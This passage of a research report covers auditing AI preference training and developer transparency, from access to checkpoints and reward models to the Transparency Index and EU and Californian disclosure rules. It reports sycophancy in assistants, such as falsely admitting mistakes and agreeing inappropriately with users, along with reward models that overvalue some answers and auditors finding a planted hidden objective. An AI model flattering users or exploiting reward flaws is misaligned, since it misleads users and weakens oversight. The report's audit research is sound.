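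Even with only four teams, one success is enough to show that a team with a given kind of access can find a hidden objective, whereas a failure may only mean that the team chose the wrong method or ran out of time. The result also applies most directly to a flaw like this one, which somebody had planted deliberately and the teams were searching for. An auditor of a commercial model may be looking for an accidental flaw, and doesn't know whether there is one.

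### Open weights without the steps between

Researchers studying a model that somebody else trained can often compare only the beginning and end of post-training. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) ran into this limit while studying forecasts in *Is Capability a Liability?*. They gave language models the first 60 steps of a simulated epidemic as plain numbers. Infections grew exponentially over those steps, and an intervention later brought them down. More capable models followed the early growth more closely and so put the top of their predicted range much too high.

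To see whether post-training contributed, the researchers compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 at 70 and 405 billion parameters on 100 simulated epidemics. Their error measure covers the whole predicted range, so an upper end that is far too high increases the error. For forecasts 210 steps ahead, post-training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of the epidemics with the smaller model and in 63% with the larger one. It had no such effect on series that grew in a straight line without a crash.

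Merrill and colleagues write that their comparison "bundles RLHF with broader post-training", and they attribute this large effect to post-training as a whole. Without Meta's intermediate checkpoints, they couldn't separate DPO from supervised fine-tuning. The model might have learned overconfidence from annotators' preference for confident forecasts, or it might equally have learned it by imitating example answers.

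Checkpoints from just before and just after DPO would help narrow down the source of the error. The preference stage would be the most likely cause if most of the error appeared between them, but that round could be ruled out if the error was already there before it. Comparing only the endpoints can also hide changes that cancel out, such as the fall and recovery in Tülu 3's mathematics score.

Researchers could run the forecasting test on Tülu 3 today, because it is built on the same two base models and its checkpoints are public. The result would show which stage of Ai2's process, if any, makes forecasts worse. It would be only weak evidence about Meta's process, which used different data and repeated its steps.

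With a complete set of checkpoints, researchers can find where a change happened, but not why. If forecasts got worse during DPO, a researcher would need the comparisons to check whether people had chosen the confident answers, and the code and settings to check whether the algorithm had exaggerated a weak preference. Christian and colleagues could separate these possibilities for their own reward models because they held the data and settings fixed and changed only the base model.

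### Whether black-box access is enough

An auditor with black-box access can only send prompts to a model and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits require more access than this. Research on preference training gives some support to this view, because each further kind of access has allowed researchers to run a test that they could not run with the model's answers alone.

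| Access | Test it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Measure how it behaves | Sharma and colleagues' tests of five assistants |
| A reward model's scores | Find answers it overvalues | Christian and colleagues' search of every token |
| Logits from two versions of a model | Look for what training changed | *Diff Mining* |
| A reward model's weights | Search efficiently for longer answers with extreme scores | Christian and colleagues' search for multi-token answers |
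| The comparisons | Find out what people rewarded | Bhattacharjee and colleagues' three datasets |

Having a reward model's weights, rather than only its scores, mostly makes research more efficient, but that can determine whether an analysis is feasible. Researchers can score all 256,000 one-token answers, but there are about 65 billion two-token answers. Instead of scoring all of those, Christian and colleagues used the reward model's gradients, which indicate how changing an answer would change its score and can be calculated only from the weights.

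*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and has advantages. The auditor tests the system itself rather than a description of it, can repeat the test easily, and can use the same test on models with quite different designs. Black-box access also avoids some of the risks of deeper access.

Researchers have learned a lot from behavioural tests. Sharma and colleagues challenged assistants with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 more recent models and found that all of them agreed inappropriately more often after reading a one-paragraph profile of the user. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Both tests needed only ordinary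 access to the models.

The second result also shows that a black-box test reflects a system's behavior only under the conditions the auditor reproduces. A product that remembers its users may give the model a profile like this, and an auditor testing it from a new account would then underestimate its sycophancy. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* therefore overstates the case for black-box tests when it claims that their results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice.

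The two sides disagree less than the first paper's title suggests, because the second also discusses when auditors need stronger access. The access needed depends on the question. Deciding whether a chatbot is safe for medical advice mostly requires knowing what it says to patients, and careful behavioural tests can show much of that. But an auditor who wants to know whether preference training made the chatbot too agreeable needs a reward model, a pair of checkpoints or the preference comparisons, because several causes can produce the same answers.

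Deeper access poses risks for developers and users. A competitor with a copy of a reward model could use it to train its own model and save much of what the developer spent on comparisons. Anyone with a copy could also search it for bad answers that score well. Sharing preference data also raises a privacy problem, because the prompts may come from real users, as many of InstructGPT's did.

These are stronger objections to publication than to access. A developer could keep a reward model on its own machines, let auditors submit answers and return only the scores. Most of the tests of public reward models described above would work this way. Christian and colleagues' search with 54 prompts would need between 7 and 14 million scores, which somebody could use to train an imitation. Auditors could reduce this risk by doing the analysis on the developer's premises and taking away only the summary.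 They could analyze preference data the same way, without copying any conversations.

Such an arrangement would probably let auditors answer most of the questions that outsiders now can't. But other researchers couldn't repeat the work, so they would have to trust the auditors and trust that the reward model on the machine was the one the developer had used in training. That trust would be harder to justify if the developer chose the auditors and could veto what they published.

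### From small public pipelines to production

Sharma and colleagues came close to directly testing whether findings from public data also apply to a developer's own models. They analysed HH-RLHF, then examined the preference model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Anthropic had trained that preference model partly on the HH-RLHF comparisons and partly on AI feedback.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested how a preference model scored different replies to users who believed one of 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. This overstates the problem, because the bare correction gave no explanation and the agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher. But for the hardest misconceptions, the model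 still favoured the agreeing reply 45% of the time.

The public comparisons mildly rewarded agreement, and a production preference model rewarded it too. The effect on behaviour was harder to predict. When the researchers used the preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, two of the measures rose. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed. The researchers could not have learned this from HH-RLHF alone.

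This evidence comes from one model in 2023, and developers have changed their methods considerably since then. Public datasets also disagree with each other, which makes them a poor guide to private ones. On invalid moral claims, people favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points in Arena but slightly disfavoured it in Community Alignment. An outsider who knows only that a developer uses human comparisons can't tell which dataset the developer's own data resembles. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test without user profiles, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across the 14 finished models, so no single small pipeline could represent them all.

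A model's leanings may not disappear just because it is bigger. Christian and colleagues compared Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion. The preference for "Freedom" over "Love" appeared in all 21 pairings and generally grew with size. However, this is evidence about language models rather than reward models, and a large developer may have enough preference data to remove such leanings.

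Findings about mechanisms therefore probably carry over to production models better than numbers do. If a production reward model gives higher scores to agreement, then according to Shapira and colleagues' analysis, training will tend to increase agreement, whatever the size of the model. Outsiders don't know how often production reward models score agreement higher. Shapira and colleagues' test needs only 128 scored answers per prompt, so a developer could let an outsider run it on a private reward model without revealing the model's weights or training data.

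## What developers disclose, and what the law makes them disclose

Developers decide whether to allow a test like that, and many don't tell the public which stages their training has. The most systematic record of what they disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published three times since 2023. The law has required some disclosure in the EU since August 2025 and in California since January 2026.

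### How the 2025 index was made

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which appears to be the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a piece of information, such as the size of the training data, and a company earns a point for disclosing it in enough detail. Of these indicators, 34 are "upstream", meaning they concern what goes into a model, including data, labour and computing. The others concern the model itself and how people use it.

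The researchers contacted 23 companies and asked each to write a report on its flagship model. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. For six others (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the researchers wrote the report themselves from public documents, using an AI agent to help search. Two people separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to their reports, and scores rose by almost 10 points on average during this exchange.

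The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the other six averaged 25. Part of the difference is that a company can use its report to publish information that was not public before. Anthropic, which scored 46, and DeepSeek, which scored 32, might therefore have scored higher if they had written their own reports, although both did comment on their scores.

The index also misses some of the most open developers. Zhipu did not respond and NVIDIA declined to take part, although both have published detailed accounts of their post-training. Wan and colleagues score only companies, which rules out the non-profit Ai2. The index is therefore a better guide to the openness of the best-known companies than to how much developers in general have disclosed about RLHF.

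### The indicators that bear on RLHF

About ten of the indicators would help someone studying preference training. Some totals in the table are ranges because they come from each company's score on a group of related indicators.

| Indicator | What a company must disclose | Companies that met it, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| New human-generated data | The five largest sources of data that people made for this model | Between 1 and 9 |
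| Instructions | What the developer told those people to do | Between 1 and 8 |
| Labour practices | Their pay, main locations and protections | Between 1 and 9 |
| Training stages | Every step that substantially changed the model | Roughly half |
| Training objectives | What each stage was meant to do | Roughly half |
| Capabilities | What post-training specifically aimed to improve | 7 |
| Effect of safety measures | A test of what post-training safety measures achieved | 3 |
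| Code access | Code with which others can train and run the model | 1 (IBM) |
| Replicability | Where to obtain the public and third-party training data | 1 or 2 (IBM, possibly Writer) |
| Outside access to data | An independent party that can see the training data | 1 or 2 (IBM, possibly Writer) |

OpenAI, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero on the first three indicators, which cover labellers. Meta scored zero on the instructions indicator. Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and Mistral were among the companies that didn't adequately disclose their training stages.

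A point doesn't always mean that the public learned something. A company can earn the point for labour practices by disclosing that it doesn't know how its vendors treat their workers, and a point for what it pays to license data by explaining that its contracts forbid it to say. These rules are reasonable, since a company can't publish what it doesn't know, but they make the total score a poor measure of how much information is available.

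None of the 100 indicators is about the reward model. A company could score 100 without publishing who or what judged its model's answers during reinforcement learning, how accurate that judge was, or how much weight its scores had. Outsiders would have needed this information to explain the flattery in GPT-4o.

### What IBM's 95 leaves out

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and earned every upstream point. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which houses the index, published IBM's answers in the *IBM Transparency Report*. IBM lists four training stages for its Granite models, the last of which is RLHF. For that stage it used PPO and best-of-N sampling, in which the model generates several answers and the training process keeps the best.

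But IBM also answered that it had acquired no new human-generated data, and it received all three labeller points because it had no new labellers to describe. The preferences must have come from somewhere else, perhaps public datasets, data that IBM licenses from several companies (one called Scale, presumably Scale AI), or the models it used to generate synthetic data for reinforcement learning. IBM doesn't specify which. Its training meets the broad reading (c) and very probably the preference reading (b), but the report doesn't show whether it meets the strict reading (a).

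The other upstream points have similar limits. A company's public code doesn't have to match the code it uses internally, and IBM mentions code for pretraining and fine-tuning in its answer but none for RLHF. To earn the replicability point, a company must list the public and third-party data it used but needn't describe data it made itself, so a company that made all its preference data could earn the point without disclosing any of it. IBM also estimates that $2 million of the $10 million cost of its 8-billion-parameter model went on post-training and related experiments. It calculated this from processor-hours at market prices, so the figure wouldn't include payments to labellers.

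In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the model o3, OpenAI writes that some of the training data came from "human trainers and researchers", but answers "Not disclosed" to the questions about human sources, instructions and labour practices. OpenAI got no points on these questions even though it evidently had labellers, while IBM got three for reporting that it had hired none. Someone comparing only the scores could easily conclude that IBM had explained its labelling.

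The centre and a related Stanford institute have partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues say the partnerships didn't affect the scores. IBM's answers are public and many are very specific, so readers can check most of its points.

### Open weights and the fall in the average

A developer that releases a model's weights may still reveal very little about how it trained the model. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26, an average of about 30, although all three had released the weights of the models the index covered. Releasing weights earns one point directly and makes a model's size and architecture hard to hide, so these companies did fairly well on basic information about the model. But of the five indicators on the properties of the training data, each company met only the one for the data's size. AI21 Labs and IBM, the other two companies with open weights, averaged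 about 80.

The average score for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, but the test had become harder, so the difference doesn't measure a change in openness. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same; the researchers adapted 36 from older ones and added 55 new ones. For instance, a company could previously earn a point with almost any description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically worked on in post-training.

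The mix of companies had also changed. The nine companies in both editions saw their average fall by only 5 or 6 points, to 49, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. So about two-thirds of the fall in the overall average comes from scoring different companies. Among the nine, IBM gained 31 points and Mistral lost 37, partly because Mistral's flagship model no longer had open weights.

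Some losses were real, however, and Meta's are the most relevant to RLHF. In 2024, when the index covered Llama 2, Meta earned points for disclosing its instructions to labellers, its training stages and its objectives. It lost all three with Llama 4, for which it released no technical report. Its earlier accounts of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 are among the best public evidence of how a large developer buys and uses human preferences.

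Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before. The index has persuaded companies to disclose new information, on an average of about 17 indicators per company in 2024. If fewer companies respond to such pressure, researchers will depend more on what the law requires companies to disclose.

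### European and Californian rules

Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. They must also give a shorter set of information to companies that build products on the models, and publish the summary of training content that OpenAI and Anthropic filled in differently. Wan and colleagues observe that the Act requires little disclosure to the public.

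Regulators can learn much more than the public. Under Annex XI of the Act, the documentation must cover the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise for, and where the data came from. For models the Act classes as posing systemic risk, mainly the largest ones, the documentation must also describe alignment and fine-tuning. A developer that used RLHF could hardly describe all this fully without mentioning it.

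A Code of Practice by 13 independent experts provides a standard form for this documentation. (One of the 13, Rishi Bommasani, is also a lead researcher on the transparency index.) Developers who use the form describe the main stages of training, and its sample answer includes post-training on human preferences. They also describe how they had data annotated, though they could probably do this in general terms without attaching their labelling instructions.

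By contrast, everything that California's AB 2013 makes developers disclose is public. Developers of generative AI must post a summary of their training datasets on their websites, including the sources, the approximate number of data points and the types of label. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it should cover preference data. But a developer could probably comply by writing that it had bought between 100,000 and a million comparisons with human preference labels. Readers would then know that the developer collects human preferences, which they can't tell from OpenAI's EU form, but not how it uses them.

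| Rule | Who sees the information | Preference data | Labeller instructions | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Covered as training data | Not named; the Code's form covers how data was annotated | Not named; may come under what the model is designed to optimise for |
| EU information for customers | Companies that build on the model | Type and origin of data | Not covered | Not covered |
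| EU summary of training content | Everyone | Covered, but with no box of its own | Not covered | Not covered |
| California's AB 2013 | Everyone | Covered, with types of label | Not covered | Not covered |

None of these rules requires a developer to publish its labeller instructions or release a reward model. Outsiders still rely on OpenAI to disclose voluntarily what it told its labellers to reward.

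The European rules also have gaps. Models that were on the market before August 2025, such as GPT-4o, don't have to comply until August 2027. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence still have to publish the summary, but they needn't prepare documentation for regulators or customers unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act thus treats open weights as a partial substitute for documentation, which works poorly for preference training because nobody can learn anything about the labelling from the finished weights.

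Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. When Wan and colleagues finished the index, seven of their 13 companies had signed in full, xAI had signed in part, and AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney had not signed. The signatories (including xAI) averaged 45 points and the others 34, but this isn't good evidence that the Code makes companies more open. Without IBM, the signatories' average would be 38, and most of the difference between the groups came from disclosures about how the models are used and monitored after release, rather than about training. The Code was also too new to have had much effect. It encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of their documentation, but it can't require this because the Act doesn't.

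Wan and colleagues designed their data indicators to match the EU's form, so they expect the training summaries to raise scores in the next edition. The summaries will probably add less to what is known about RLHF, because the form has no separate box for preference data.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand a developer's documentation, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

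These powers can give the Commission more access to preference training than academic researchers have. When it evaluates a model, the Commission can request access through what the Act calls "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". If it obtained intermediate checkpoints or reward scores this way, its experts could run most of the tests that researchers have run on public models. But a developer might argue that a reward model isn't part of the model it has put on the market, and the Act doesn't explicitly settle the point.

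Missing documents are the simplest breaches to pursue. Anyone can see that a summary is missing, and AIAL, which indexes the EU summaries, assessed 39 of them around enforcement day and counted 20 that developers had still not published. A vague account of post-training in confidential documentation is much harder to notice, because only the authorities can read it. The Commission can also demand documentation without making the demand public, so outsiders may not find out how often it does.

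### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should have outside evaluators working inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing this. The law does not require such access. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same month that OpenAI would match the commitment.

How much this helps researchers study RLHF depends on what the evaluators can access. If they could read the labeller instructions, submit answers to the reward model and compare checkpoints, they could examine directly whether human preferences had made a model more flattering. If they worked in the building but only tested finished models, they would learn little about training that a customer couldn't. The companies could mean either by "embedded". The proposal also aimed to slow the development of dangerous capabilities,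 so evaluators may reasonably put cyberattacks and loss of control ahead of sycophancy.

Outside access to training data has a precedent. IBM said the auditing firm Schellman had direct access to the training data for its Granite models, as part of a certification against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. OpenAI answered the same question "Not disclosed". Five of the 13 companies in the index, including Anthropic and OpenAI, named the outside parties they had hired to assess their models' risks. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore used to working with outside evaluators, but neither had received the index's point for letting one see the training data.

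### The case for secrecy, and the answers to it

Anthropic withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that it was "proprietary" and that the company was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. This reason is easy to believe for preference data, since some developers already pay vendors extra for exclusive material. A competitor that knew which prompts, instructions and reward weights had worked could avoid many failed experiments.

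Wan and colleagues point out that some companies disclose nearly everything. IBM met all 34 upstream indicators while Midjourney and Mistral met none, and at least one company scored close to full marks in each of the larger groups of upstream indicators. Scores should vary less if commercial pressure made secrecy unavoidable. They conclude that the differences mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency.

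IBM's high score is good evidence that disclosure is possible, but weaker evidence that it isn't costly. IBM earned the score for a model with 8 billion parameters that cost an estimated $10 million, and few competitors would need its recipe. A company with one of the strongest models has more to lose. IBM also sells mainly to businesses, which want to know what went into a model before they take on its risks, so openness helps it win customers. Openness may do little for a company whose customers mostly want a good chatbot. The four companies in the index that aim their models mainly at businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that offer theirs to both businesses and consumers.

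Google argued that the amount of compute, parameter count, architecture and a summary of the data might each be harmless to disclose, but that competitors or attackers could combine them to reconstruct its methods. That is a fair objection to publishing everything in detail, though the index requires little detail. Many figures need only one significant digit, and data disclosures need to cover only the five largest sources of each kind. A developer could say that it used about a million comparisons, roughly half of them made by people, which would be informative about its RLHF without helping a competitor much.

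Google also warned that information about training data could help people poison it by planting material that corrupts the model. The danger is real for a company that trains on its users' ratings. Users in Meta's experiment gave hearts to about one message in 1,000, so at that rate 10,000 false hearts would match the genuine ones on 10 million messages. Secrecy offers limited protection, though, because anyone who sees a thumbs-up button can guess that it might affect training. Filtering out suspicious ratings would probably help more.

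People might search a published reward model for flaws. That risk is a reason for developers to keep the model private, but not to conceal what kind of data they trained it on.

On security in general, Wan and colleagues cite the indicator on how companies protect their models' weights from theft, where companies might be expected to be especially cautious. Eight of the 13 disclosed enough to earn the point, including Anthropic and Google, which had both given security as a reason for withholding other information. This suggests that a company can describe its precautions in general terms without making them easier to get past.

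Wan and colleagues suggest that companies facing copyright lawsuits have another reason not to list their training data. This explains secrecy about web pages and books better than secrecy about preference data. A company that pays people to compare its own model's answers is unlikely to face a copyright claim over their choices.

Privacy is a better reason to withhold the data itself when the prompts come from real users. But developers can publish their labeller instructions, and how many comparisons came from people and how many from models, without revealing anyone's conversations. In 2022, OpenAI described InstructGPT's labelling in detail but kept its customers' prompts private.
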